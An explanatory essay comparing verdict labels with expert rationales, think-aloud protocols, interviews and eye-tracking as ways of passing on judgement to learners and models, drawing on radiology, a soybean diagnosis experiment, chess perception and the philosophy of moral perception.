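# Whether experts' explanations and process records transmit their judgement better than verdict labels

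## What can be recorded of an expert's judgement

Expert judgement is an experienced practitioner's ability to reach a sound conclusion about a particular case, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray needs a closer look, whether a contract leaves a client exposed, or which of two answers to a question is better. Teachers try to pass this ability on to students, and machine-learning developers try to pass it on to models. Both depend on what the expert records when she judges a case. Most often this is a verdict label, which gives only her conclusion. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and the study of expertise have also collected fuller records, hoping that a learner can get from them her reasons and perhaps the way she saw the case.

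### Six records of one reading

In an invented case, a radiologist reads the chest X-ray of a 63-year-old man who has been coughing for six weeks. She sees a faint patch about a centimetre across near the top of the right lung, partly behind the collarbone. The patch could be the end of the first rib, where cartilage hardens with age and can look like a lump in the lung. But it sits a little too high for that, and she finds nothing like it on the left. She sends him for a CT scan, which shows the chest in slices. *The diagnostic performance and clinical value of deep learning-based nodule detection system* lists the top of the lung among the places where readers tend to miss nodules, which are small rounded growths.

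Six kinds of record could survive of her reading.

| Record | Who makes it, and when | What it might hold for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict label | The radiologist, on finishing | "Scan" |
| Written rationale | The radiologist, after reaching the verdict | "Ill-defined 1 cm opacity at the right apex, no counterpart on the left. CT advised." |
| Think-aloud recording | The radiologist, while reading; a researcher records and transcribes | "Heart's fine… something up here on the right… rib end? No, too high…" |
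| Marks on a trainee's reading | A trainee writes the steps; the radiologist marks them afterwards | "Heart size normal": right. "Density at right apex is the first rib": wrong. "No scan needed": wrong |
| Interview | An interviewer and the radiologist, days or weeks later | She checks behind the collarbones early, because she once missed a tumour there |
| Eye-movement trace | An eye tracker, while she reads | Nearly a second on the right apex, a jump to the left apex, a return to the right |

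A verdict label takes the expert only a moment, but it leaves out almost everything behind the verdict. The label "scan" doesn't show where the patch was, how sure she was, or whether she would still have wanted a scan if the patient had been a man of thirty. Such labels are still commonly used for training because outlining the diseased area on every film takes so much labour. As Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) explain in *Creation and Validation of a Chest X-Ray Dataset with Eye-tracking*, large public collections of X-rays therefore often have one label for each whole image, and developers leave the model to find the relevant part.

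A rationale is the reason an expert gives for a verdict, usually in writing and usually after she has reached it. In radiology, the rationale is given in the report. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, a review of six sets of professional guidelines, found that most ask for clinical information first, then findings, an answer to the clinical question, alternative diagnoses where needed, and a conclusion. This order suits an argument but need not match the order in which the radiologist noticed things. Only three of the six ask for normal findings, so a report may omit a clear left lung even if it helped her decide. Reports can also omit visible abnormalities. For *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist compared 40 chest X-rays with their reports and found fluid around the lungs, emphysema and surgical clips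 that the reports left out. Most of the omissions were routine, though some mattered clinically. The report's reader is usually the doctor who ordered the X-ray and wants to know what to do next, but a learner needs more information than that doctor does.

A think-aloud protocol is a recording of a person saying what she is thinking while she does a task. It is one kind of process trace, which is any record made during the work. In *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* (Yoon, Boutis and colleagues, 2020), participants voiced their thoughts while interpreting X-rays of children's elbows, without stopping to describe or explain those thoughts. If they were silent for about ten seconds, the experimenter said only "Keep talking". Just after each diagnosis, they went back over their thinking from the first thought they could remember. The recording still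 has gaps, because people put the task ahead of speaking and leave some thoughts unspoken. A radiologist who recognises a nodule at once has no intermediate steps to report, so the recording may contain little more than her verdict.

An expert who marks a trainee's reading starts from someone else's work. In many teaching hospitals, according to *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*, trainee radiologists write preliminary readings out of hours and senior radiologists review them the next morning. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* treats such review as a safety net and a chance to teach. If the trainee sets out his reading in steps, the senior radiologist's marks show where it went wrong, for example that he saw a patch but took it for bone. If he overlooked the patch, his conclusion would be wrong but there would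 be no line about the patch for her to mark. She could add the missing line, but she would then be writing a rationale rather than marking his reading.

The interview belongs to cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews and observations that draw out the cues, decisions and knowledge an expert uses. A cue is a feature of a case that bears on the verdict, such as the patch. One common form is the critical decision method, which *Designing for implementation* describes as a semi-structured interview about past events. The interviewer takes the radiologist back through the case and asks what she noticed first, what else it could have been, and what a beginner would have got wrong. Her answers can also reveal general habits, such as checking behind the collarbones, that the other records would show only by chance. But the interview takes place afterwards, and it depends on her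 memory and on what she can put into words. Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, warn that experts leave out steps when they describe what they do.

An eye tracker shines infrared light on the eye and uses the reflection to work out where on the screen a person is looking. It records fixations, which are pauses of roughly a tenth of a second or more, and the jumps between them. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) point out in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* that most people do not remember where they looked, so the radiologist could not supply this record herself. But the record contains no words, so a long pause on the patch may mean that she has recognised a nodule or that she cannot make out what it is. Existing measures of eye movement also capture little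 about the decision that follows.

These records can be collected at the same time. Karargyris and colleagues tracked one radiologist's gaze over 1,083 chest X-rays while he dictated his reports, and released the gaze data, the audio and the transcribed text together.

### How a model learns from them

A model here is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and training means changing those values until the outputs improve by some measure. The simplest measure is how closely the output matches a target. If the model assigns "scan" a probability of 0.3 for the film, and the radiologist labelled it "scan", the training procedure shifts the values slightly to raise that probability, then goes on to the next film. The target can also be text. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and developers can train it to give a high probability to each next piece of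 the radiologist's written rationale, or of a think-aloud or interview transcript. Developers can also use gaze in training, as in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, which used radiologists' eye movements to train a model for chest X-rays.

When a model learns from a reward, it produces its own outputs, receives a score for each, and is trained to make high-scoring outputs more likely. No expert can score every output of a long training run, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents this as a way to need less human input. The reward model takes in an output, such as a draft report on the X-ray, and returns one number that predicts how much people would like it.

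Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the technique, sets out the usual recipe. People see two outputs for the same request and choose the better one. If the reward model gives output A the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), the standard formula turns the difference into a probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

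Suppose the reward model scores two draft reports on the man's X-ray at 2.0 and 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that the radiologist prefers the first draft. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to her actual choice. The penalty is about 0.20 if she chooses the first draft and about 1.70 if she chooses the second, which leads to a larger correction.

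Comparing two drafts is attractive because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the comparison shows only that the chosen draft was better than the other, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong.

Outcome supervision scores only the final answer or verdict, while process supervision scores each step, as well as or instead of the final answer. Suppose a model writes: "The heart is enlarged. The patch at the right apex is the first rib. Send for a scan." The radiologist also recommended a scan, but the first two statements are false. Outcome supervision would reward the whole passage because the verdicts match, while process supervision would mark both false statements wrong.

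### Four tests of transmission

Whether a record has passed on the radiologist's judgement depends on what the learner should be able to do afterwards. Learners, human or machine, can pick up a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right verdict in the training cases but does not make it right. Suppose the hospital's lung clinic has its own X-ray machine, which prints a small white square in the corner of each film, and most patients with suspicious patches come through that clinic. We can then distinguish four kinds of agreement with the radiologist.

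- Familiar-case agreement: the learner gives the expert's verdict on new cases like the training cases. On next month's films from the same hospital, it asks for a scan where she would.
- Separated-case agreement: the learner gives the expert's verdict on cases where the true cue and its usual companions come apart. It asks for a scan when a film has the patch and no square, and does not when a film has the square and clear lungs.
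- Agreement in reasons: the learner names the same grounds for the verdict as the expert. Asked why this man needs a scan, it names the patch at the right apex and the lack of a match on the left.
- Agreement in noticing: the learner, unprompted, picks out the same features of a case as the expert. Handed the film with no hint, it picks out the patch and the clear left apex.

A learner can do well on familiar films and badly on films where the suspicious patch and the white square no longer go together. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 films show a patch, and that the square appears on 95 of those and on 10 of the 900 clear films. A learner that goes by the square alone agrees with the radiologist on 985 of the 1,000 films, and will do equally well on the next thousand if the proportions hold. On a test of 100 films, 25 for each combination of patch and square, its agreement drops to 50 per cent,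 which is chance level, because it misjudges every film that has one without the other. If every training film had had both or neither, the verdict labels would have fitted a rule based on the patch and a rule based on the square equally well.

A model trained on real X-rays can learn a shortcut. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on the film, so the model can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) explains that such a model appears to perform well only while the shortcut is present. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) creates this problem deliberately. Its training set has 576 films with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither, while its test set has 25 patients for each of the four possible combinations. The model's score is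 its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

A learner that succeeds on cases where the patch and the square appear separately may still not agree with the expert in other ways. An image classifier may respond only to the patch and yet be unable to name it. A language model may write "opacity at the right apex" because the phrase is common in the expert's reports, while its verdict still depends on the square. Noticing the patch is different from both naming it and basing a verdict on it, because a question can draw the learner's attention to it. A student who agrees, once someone points to the patch, that it is there and calls for a scan might have put the film down without noticing it on an ordinary shift, when nobody points it out.

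### Why it matters what one asks for

If right answers were always available, developers could train the learner on them and check it against them, and the form of the expert's record would matter less. For chest X-rays, a later CT scan comes close to providing a right answer. But in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, 44.6 per cent of the 3,573 abnormalities confirmed by CT were not visible on the matching X-ray. A scan can therefore show whether the man has a nodule, but not whether a good reader should have suspected one from his X-ray. For the quality of an essay, or the wisdom of accepting a clause in a contract, there may be no right answer to check against. The expert's judgement is then the only standard, and all four tests measure agreement with her, including with her mistakes.

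An expert's time is also scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *‘Alarm bells should be ringing’*, reports a worsening shortage of radiologists across the United Kingdom, and *UK radiology workforce gap widens* puts the shortfall at 32 per cent. Developers of language models face the same constraint in what they pay for human judgement. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) assumes that "fuzzy" tasks will need expert supervision, and that this supervision will cost more as models produce more complex work.

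Someone therefore has to decide what to ask the expert for. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), language models sorted transcripts of tutoring sessions by a written guide and disagreed about some of them. The experts could edit proposed changes to the guide, answer questions about the disagreements, or label the disputed cases and give their reasons. Records also differ in how much of the expert's time they take. An eye tracker adds little to the time a reading takes, a rationale adds some minutes, and an interview may take an hour for one patient. A film-by-film comparison ignores these differences and so favours the records that take longer. If a radiologist could have labelled five films in the time she took to explain one, the explanation has to teach more than five labels would to be worth the time.

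## What verdict labels carry and what they leave open

A learner can often get a great deal from an expert's verdicts alone, and a developer should know how much before paying her for explanations. In an early experiment at the University of Illinois, a computer given only diagnosed cases produced better rules for recognising soybean diseases than researchers wrote from what plant pathologists told them.

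### The soybean experiment

PLANT/ds was a program that asked a grower about a sick plant and suggested which disease it had. In 1983, Michalski, Davis and colleagues described in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* how they obtained two sets of rules for it.

The first set of rules came from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis, written out formally. Each rule could separate the main signs of a disease from signs that merely support the diagnosis, and the program gave the main signs 80 per cent of the score and the supporting signs 20 per cent. Suppose it is August, rainfall and temperature are normal, and the plant has abnormal leaves with mildew on their upper surface. The plant has all three main signs of powdery mildew and one of the two supporting signs, so the rule scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In the article's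 worked example, the rule for downy mildew scores 0.79 on the same plant. If the mildew were on the underside of the leaves, powdery mildew would score 0.64 and downy mildew 0.9. The program named the disease with the highest score as its first choice and listed any others within 0.2 of it.

A learning program produced the second set without being given any reasons. It received several hundred cases, each listing symptoms, growing conditions and a pathologist's diagnosis, and identified which combinations went with which disease. The researchers then ran both sets on 340 cases.

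| Result on 340 cases | Rules from pathologists' descriptions | Rules learned from diagnosed cases |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those listed | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis offered | 2.1% | 0% |
| Diseases listed per case, on average | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules put the right disease on the list nearly every time, and fell behind the other rules mainly in ranking it first. It looks as though the pathologists named the right symptoms but the rules weighed them badly. The researchers may have caused some of this, since they assumed the 80/20 split and counted every sign within each part equally. But they chose the scoring method and cut-off for each set of rules separately, by experiment, so they did not judge the pathologists' rules by a method fitted to the others. They tested their own rendering of the pathologists' words, and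 a better rendering might have narrowed the gap.

Michalski drew a general lesson from this work in 1986, when he, Mozetic and colleagues wrote in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* that experts are better at supplying good examples of their decisions than at turning their knowledge into rules. They had applied a later program of the same family to patient records from a cancer institute in Ljubljana. For breast cancer, its simplest rules correctly predicted whether the disease would return in 68 per cent of cases, against 64 per cent for five specialists. For finding where a cancer had started, its best rules were right in 41 per cent of cases, against 42 per cent for four cancer specialists. These results support learning from examples, but they are weaker evidence for learning from experts. The labels in both tasks recorded what had actually happened to the patient or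 where the tumour was, so a program could outperform doctors without learning anything about how they judge.

Pathologists supplied the soybean labels, but the labels were not the only expert knowledge the learning program received. Before giving it any diagnoses, the researchers chose 41 descriptors of a plant and its surroundings. They picked ones that were relevant to the diseases and that a grower could report reliably in the field, and they limited the possible values to differences that might change a diagnosis. Leaf spots, for instance, could be recorded as absent, present with yellow halos, or present without them. Someone who knew soybeans had already decided that halos were worth recording, so the program had only to learn how to combine the values. The experiment is therefore fairly described as comparing labels plus a list of cues with explanations plus the same list.

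One of the learned rules also shows that agreement on verdicts may reveal little about agreement in reasons. Purple seed stain turns seeds purple, and a pathologist explaining the diagnosis to a student would surely start with the colour. Its rule offers two ways to reach the diagnosis, and the second requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. That works as long as no other disease in the collection fits the same description, and the 97.6 per cent figure suggests that few did.

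Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, later tried to rework the experiment. According to her notes, which Bloedorn (1992) passed on to the keepers of a public data collection in *Soybean data explanation*, she scored some cases by hand with the pathologists' rules and could not reproduce the published results, even for simple rules. One rule, for a root rot, required less rain than normal, yet all ten cases of that disease in her file had more than normal. But her file, which described each plant by 35 features, was not the original. In 144 cases it recorded both a normal stem and a plant that had fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Correcting these contradictions barely changed her average results. Her notes are a reason to treat the exact margin of 25.8 points with caution, but they don't establish whether the rules, the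 data or her reconstruction was at fault.

### Formulas that beat the judge, and pigeons

A decade earlier, psychologists had found that a formula fitted to a judge's own verdicts can predict the truth better than the judge. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from personality-test scores how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, he calculated the weighted sum of the eleven test scores that best matched the psychologist's ratings. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 on average with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the formulas' results correlated 0.31. Robyn Dawes found the same pattern in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The committee's ratings of applicants correlated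 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of those students, while a formula fitted to the committee's ratings correlated 0.25.

The usual explanation is that a judge gives similar cases different verdicts because she is tired on one day or impressed by an irrelevant detail on another. The formula keeps what is regular in her verdicts and drops the rest. If that is right, a learner trained on her labels can judge better than she does, without any explanation from her.

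But the formula may depend less on the judge than it seems to. In *Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan (1974) replaced the fitted weights with random ones, keeping only their direction, so a score that had counted towards psychosis still did. The average correlation on the psychiatric data was 0.30 with random weights and 0.34 with equal weights. The psychologists' way of weighing the scores had therefore added almost nothing. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the skill lies in choosing the right variables, after which simply adding them is enough. In Goldberg's data, as with the soybeans, other people had chosen the variables before the learning began.

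In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, Levenson and colleagues (2015) showed pigeons magnified images of breast tissue and gave them food for pecking one coloured button when the tissue was malignant and another when it was benign. Over about two weeks, the birds' accuracy rose from chance to around 85 per cent, and they did well on images they had not seen before. Their only guidance was the verdict on each image, since a pigeon could not follow an explanation about cell nuclei.

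The birds also learned to spot the tiny specks of calcium that can signal cancer on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In a third task, they had to sort suspicious masses on mammograms into benign and malignant, which radiologists also find hard. The birds memorised the training images but could not apply what they had learned to new ones. The feedback was of the same kind in all three tasks, but the tasks differed in how easily the birds could see the feature that the verdicts depended on.

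### How many labels it takes

Labels can be enough when the learner knows the possible rules and can choose the cases. Suppose an expert decides every case by one of ten yes/no cues, and the learner knows this but not which cue she uses. The learner numbers the cues from 1 to 10 in four-digit binary, so that cue 6 is 0110, and makes up four cases. In the first case, every cue whose first digit is 1 is set to "yes" and the rest to "no". The second case does the same with the second digit, and so on. If the expert's verdicts are no, yes, yes, no, her cue is number 6.

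With well-chosen cases, four labels are always enough to identify the right cue. Three are not always enough, because three yes/no answers have only eight possible patterns and there are ten cues to tell apart. With cases drawn at random, the learner needs a few more labels. If each cue is present in half the cases, independently of the others, each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong cues, and after eight labels there is about a 97 per cent chance that only the right cue is left.

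These small numbers depend heavily on the learner's prior knowledge. Ten yes/no cues can occur in 1,024 combinations. A learner that had to allow for every possible rule would need a label for each combination, because it could infer nothing about one from the verdict on another. The soybean program did well with a few hundred cases partly because it had a short list of descriptors and looked for fairly simple rules.

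Now suppose that cues 6 and 7 are always either both present or both absent in the training cases. The labels still rule out the other eight cues quickly, but even a million labels can't show which of these two the expert uses. The expert can settle it by saying "I go by cue 6", provided that this is true and that the learner can recognise cue 6.

In practice, two cues are more likely to occur together in nearly every case than in every case. If one appears without the other in one case out of 200, the learner needs about 600 labels to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one such case. Even then, the learner would gain little by using the right cue. Using the wrong one would add only one disagreement with the expert per 200 cases, a quarter of the number her own slips would produce if she slipped once in 50.

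How many labels an explanation is worth depends on how the cues vary. If they vary independently, a radiologist who can label five films in the time it takes to explain one probably makes better use of her time by labelling. But when two cues are tied together, an explanation can be worth more than all the labels she will ever give.

A single label can show whether the expert relies on cue 6 or cue 7, without any explanation, if someone finds or constructs a case that has cue 6 but not cue 7. This often takes less work than getting an explanation, and nobody has to trust the expert's account of her own judgement. But it works only when someone already suspects that the verdicts could depend on either cue. An expert who explains a verdict or thinks aloud over a case may name the deciding cue before anyone has thought to ask about it.

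### Shortcuts

A shortcut, such as the white square on the lung clinic's X-rays, is the wrong cue in such a pair. Since the labels fit both cues, the learner will usually use whichever is easier to detect. A sharp white square in the same corner of every film is much easier to detect than a faint patch behind a collarbone.

More labels of the same kind therefore do not fix a shortcut. A developer who doubles the number of films from the same hospital doubles the evidence for both the patch and the square. A reward model can go wrong the same way, scoring the better answer higher because of its length or tone.

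The soybean files may contain a real example. For a disease called phyllosticta leaf spot, the computer's learned rule required rainfall to be normal or lower, while the pathologists' rule required it to be normal or higher. The learned condition fitted all ten cases in Edwards's file. In a second file that Michalski's group sent her, nine cases had normal rainfall and eight had more than normal, so the learned condition would fail on eight of the 17. According to Bloedorn's copy of her notes, Edwards could not tell which file was right. If both were, the learning program had picked up the weather of the seasons when the plants were collected, whereas the pathologists had presumably seen the disease in more years. The learned rule would have passed a test on cases from the same seasons.

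Readers could notice this mistake only because both rules were written out as conditions they could compare. In a model with millions of adjustable values, the same mistake doesn't appear in any single line, so developers have to look for it by testing the model on cases where one cue appears without the other.

### When the experts disagree

So far the expert has been consistent, or nearly so, but two competent experts often give the same case different verdicts, and a learner then cannot agree with both. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can tell good research proposals from poor ones in AI safety, the field that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Experts often disagree on this task. It has no answer key, so the study used the preferences of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

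A language model wrote the proposals, and four researchers rated each one on a scale from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked the labels by comparing one researcher's preference with those of the two who had not taken part in her discussion. Agreement was 53 per cent for the initial ratings, barely better than chance, and 68 per cent for post-discussion ratings in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49 per cent, slightly lower than before, so discussion alone did not improve it.

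The final test keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77 per cent of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent of the labels at its highest setting for reasoning effort, but only 48 per cent at the low setting. No other model did clearly better than chance.

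What score could a perfect judge of proposals get? Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that every researcher finds it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.77 gives p ≈ 0.87. A judge who was always right would therefore agree with the labels only 87 per cent of the time and be marked wrong on the rest. The unfiltered ratings, where agreement was 53 per cent, give p ≈ 0.62, so the same judge would score about 62 per cent. The labels in the final test came from unusually confident researchers, so they may be more reliable than this calculation assumes, and the true ceiling may be somewhat higher. All of these estimates leave room above 60 per cent, and the models fail to capture something that the researchers share.

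The ceiling limits a learner's score, but not necessarily what it can learn. If experts' errors are random, they cancel out over many labels, and the learner can judge better than any one of the experts who taught it, as Goldberg's formulas did. A test marked with the same noisy labels won't show this improvement. But if the experts disagree because they want different things, their disagreements do not cancel out, and a learner trained on their combined labels would arrive at an average that may not match the judgement of any of them.

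A verdict label alone does not show why researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues could find out because they had recorded and transcribed the discussions. In 23 per cent of the disagreements, the researchers had different factual expectations, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21 per cent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In 9 per cent, one of them did not know of relevant earlier work. More time might have removed some of these differences. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post of *TASTE* calculated that each proposal had received about ten minutes, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

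The models also took shortcuts. When Baig and colleagues showed them examples of the researchers' preferences, some models improved and others did not. Their written justifications often relied on crude regularities, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to favour. A model can reasonably infer such a preference from a handful of verdicts, but the preference is very weak evidence of whether a new proposal is good. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

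In 17 per cent of the researchers' disagreements, one of the two had misread the proposal. Their labels recorded opposite preferences, just as they would have if both had read the proposal correctly but weighed the facts differently.

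## How perceiving a case differs from judging it

A researcher who misreads a proposal makes her mistake before she weighs anything. Her verdict may still be sensible for the proposal she thinks she read. Radiologists and lawyers can make the same kind of mistake, often in subtler ways than misreading a sentence.

Perceiving a case covers which features stand out to a person, how she groups them, and what she sees the case as. When the radiologist reads the film of the man with the cough, the faint patch near the top of the right lung stands out from many other grey shapes. She groups it with the same area on the left and notices a difference between the two sides, whereas a beginner might group it with the nearby rib. She then sees the patch as a possible nodule. Judging starts only after this, when she weighs considerations such as the danger of a nodule in a man of 63 against the cost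 and radiation of a scan.

Perceiving comes before weighing because the radiologist can weigh only what she has picked out. But perceiving needn't be quick, and thinking can change it. She wondered at first whether the patch was the end of the first rib, then reasoned that it sat too high to be the rib and came to see it as something in the lung.

Four trainees could all write "no scan" for this film and each need different teaching. Ann never looks behind the collarbone. Ben's eyes rest on the patch for a full second, but he takes it for rib. Carla sees a possible nodule and applies a rule she has misremembered, that only nodules over 2 cm need a scan. Dev sees the nodule, knows the rule, and decides that a scan would worry the patient more than it would help him. Ann and Ben did not recognise the nodule, while Carla and Dev saw the film much as the radiologist did and went wrong afterwards.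 With an eye tracker, a teacher could pick out Ann, but Ben's record might look just like Carla's.

### A mother-in-law and two passengers

Philosophers have worked out this distinction mainly in ethics. In *The Idea of Perfection* (1964), Iris Murdoch argued against colleagues who took morality to consist of choices and visible acts, and who gave private thought little importance apart from them. In her example, a mother, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but pert, noisy and unrefined. M is a very correct person and treats D beautifully throughout, so her opinion never shows. Then she admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and as youthful rather than juvenile. Murdoch suggests imagining that D has emigrated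 or died, so that the change can only be in M's mind.

Anyone who recorded only how M treated D would have missed the change. M may not even have learned a new fact about D. She hears the same laughter but now perceives it as gay rather than noisy.

An opponent could reply that M has changed only in that, if she spoke her mind about D now, she would say different things than she would have three years ago. Murdoch objects that this could be true even if nothing had gone on in M's mind in between, whereas M has been doing something worthwhile. The opponent's version is still useful to anyone trying to pass on judgement, because it describes a difference that one could discover by asking M.

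It is harder to establish that M now sees D more accurately. Murdoch grants that some people would say M deludes herself, perhaps because she is reluctant to think her son made a mistake. *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience* asks whether there is any fact that makes D juvenile or refreshingly simple, and whether the talk of vision is only a metaphor. M has no check like the CT scan a radiologist can order to find out what the patch was.

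In an example by the philosopher Lawrence Blum, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train where some people are standing, including a woman with two rather full shopping bags. John is aware of the woman but isn't paying her much attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that she is uncomfortable. John may firmly believe that people should give up their seats to anyone who is struggling, and may be quite willing to do it, but he doesn't act on this belief because he hasn't noticed that the woman is struggling. Blum argues in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) that good principles and skill at deliberation may be useless to someone who does not perceive the situation accurately. An observer who saw only that John stayed seated could not tell whether he had failed to notice the woman's discomfort or had noticed it and decided he was too tired to stand.

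Philosophers disagree about how literally to take "perceive" here. Jennifer Wright (2007), in *The Role of Moral Perception in Mature Moral Agency*, argues that people can literally see that an action is cruel. Someone who watches boys kicking an old dog disapproves because she sees the cruelty, so seeing it can't be the same as disapproving. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, defend the more modest view that attention tends to go to features that make a moral difference, such as a wince of pain, and that a shift in attention can change the judgement that follows. This view is enough to explain the cases of Joan and the radiologist, since nobody doubts that discomfort or a grey patch can be visible. It explains less of M's change, because she was attending closely to D all along.

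### Why a list of rules may not be enough

Almost any feature can matter in some case, so an expert would struggle to list in advance the features someone must attend to in order to perceive a case well. In Vance and Werner's example, the colour red has no moral importance in most situations, but a red traffic light matters a great deal when a car has just hit a pedestrian. The philosopher John McDowell goes further in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), arguing that nobody could write out a good person's outlook as a set of rules.

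McDowell starts from a kind person, who can reliably tell what kindness requires in each situation. He finds it quite implausible that she does this by knowing general principles from which anyone with the facts of the case could deduce what to do. However subtle the principles she wrote down, she would meet cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong to her, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

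McDowell argues that the kind person's lack of a formula for her verdicts doesn't show that she is inconsistent, or merely deciding afresh each time. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who is adding 2 each time writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fitted the rule, which he could have recited. McDowell takes this to show that even in arithmetic, people carry on in the same way only because they share a sense of what counts as the same, and that a formula can't replace that sense.

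Often several facts in a situation could each call for a response, as when a friend is in trouble and there is also a pleasant party tonight. According to McDowell, a person's outlook shows in which fact she sees as the salient one. He adds that a virtuous person does not always reach her view by weighing the facts. A courageous person may know that she is in danger but not see the danger, in this situation, as a reason to run away. McDowell calls this silencing. *Virtuous Construal* contrasts it with the "overriding view", on which she counts the danger as a reason to run but finds a stronger reason not to.

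Wittgenstein's example removes an objection to McDowell's claim but does not prove the claim. To support it, McDowell relies largely on readers agreeing that any code they tried to write would give the wrong answer in some cases. The dispute continues. In *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, Tsu (2020) describes particularists, who deny that rules play an essential role in perceiving that an action is right or wrong, and generalists, who hold that rules do play one.

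Rules can work well in a narrow field, as the soybean program's learned rules did. But someone still had to look at the plant and report what they saw, such as whether the leaf spots had yellow halos, before the program could use its rules to weigh those observations.

A learner may acquire the outlook even if nobody can write it down. McDowell notes that pupils learn to handle new cases correctly from only a few examples of what to do and some talk about why. Such teaching resembles a small set of verdict labels with rationales. In McDowell's view, it works because teacher and pupil share a human nature and a way of life, so the pupil understands how to continue when the teacher says "and so on". A model has to get a substitute for that shared background from its earlier training.

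### Knowing more than one can tell

McDowell's kind person might be able to say what struck her in each case, even if no rule covers all of them. But sometimes people can't say what struck them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that we know some things we cannot tell. For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how.

Polanyi's explanation depends on two kinds of awareness. A person is focally aware of what she attends to, such as a face, and only subsidiarily aware of the clues she relies on to recognise it, such as the set of the eyes. She can describe the face, but may not know, or may be unsure, which clues she relies on. If she turns her full attention to one clue, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi supports this by citing Gestalt psychology, which holds that people see the parts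 of a recognised whole differently from the same parts in isolation.

On Polanyi's account, a radiologist who is asked why a patch looked like a nodule has to shift her attention from the nodule to its edges and density, which may no longer look as they did when she recognised it. This limits only what she can report. A researcher could still find the clues by altering them one at a time and seeing how her verdict changes.

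### Chess positions seen for five seconds

In chess, researchers have measured a difference in perception without relying on what players say. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory on an empty board. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the same pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

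Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees groups of pieces, such as several that defend one another, where a beginner sees single pieces. If a person can briefly hold about five items in mind, a master who sees groups of four can remember 20 pieces, while a beginner can remember only five. Scrambling the board breaks up the familiar groups. The players' pauses also fit this explanation. Players put down several pieces in quick succession, then paused or looked back at the board before the next few.

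The 1973 experiment involved only three people, and other experiments show that masters keep a small part of their advantage on scrambled boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, gathered 13 experiments with scrambled boards and found that the strongest players beat the weakest in all but the 1973 study. The advantage was roughly one extra piece recalled for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five on real positions. Gobet and Simon suggest that masters know so many groups of pieces that a few turn up on a random board by chance, and a computer simulation supported this.

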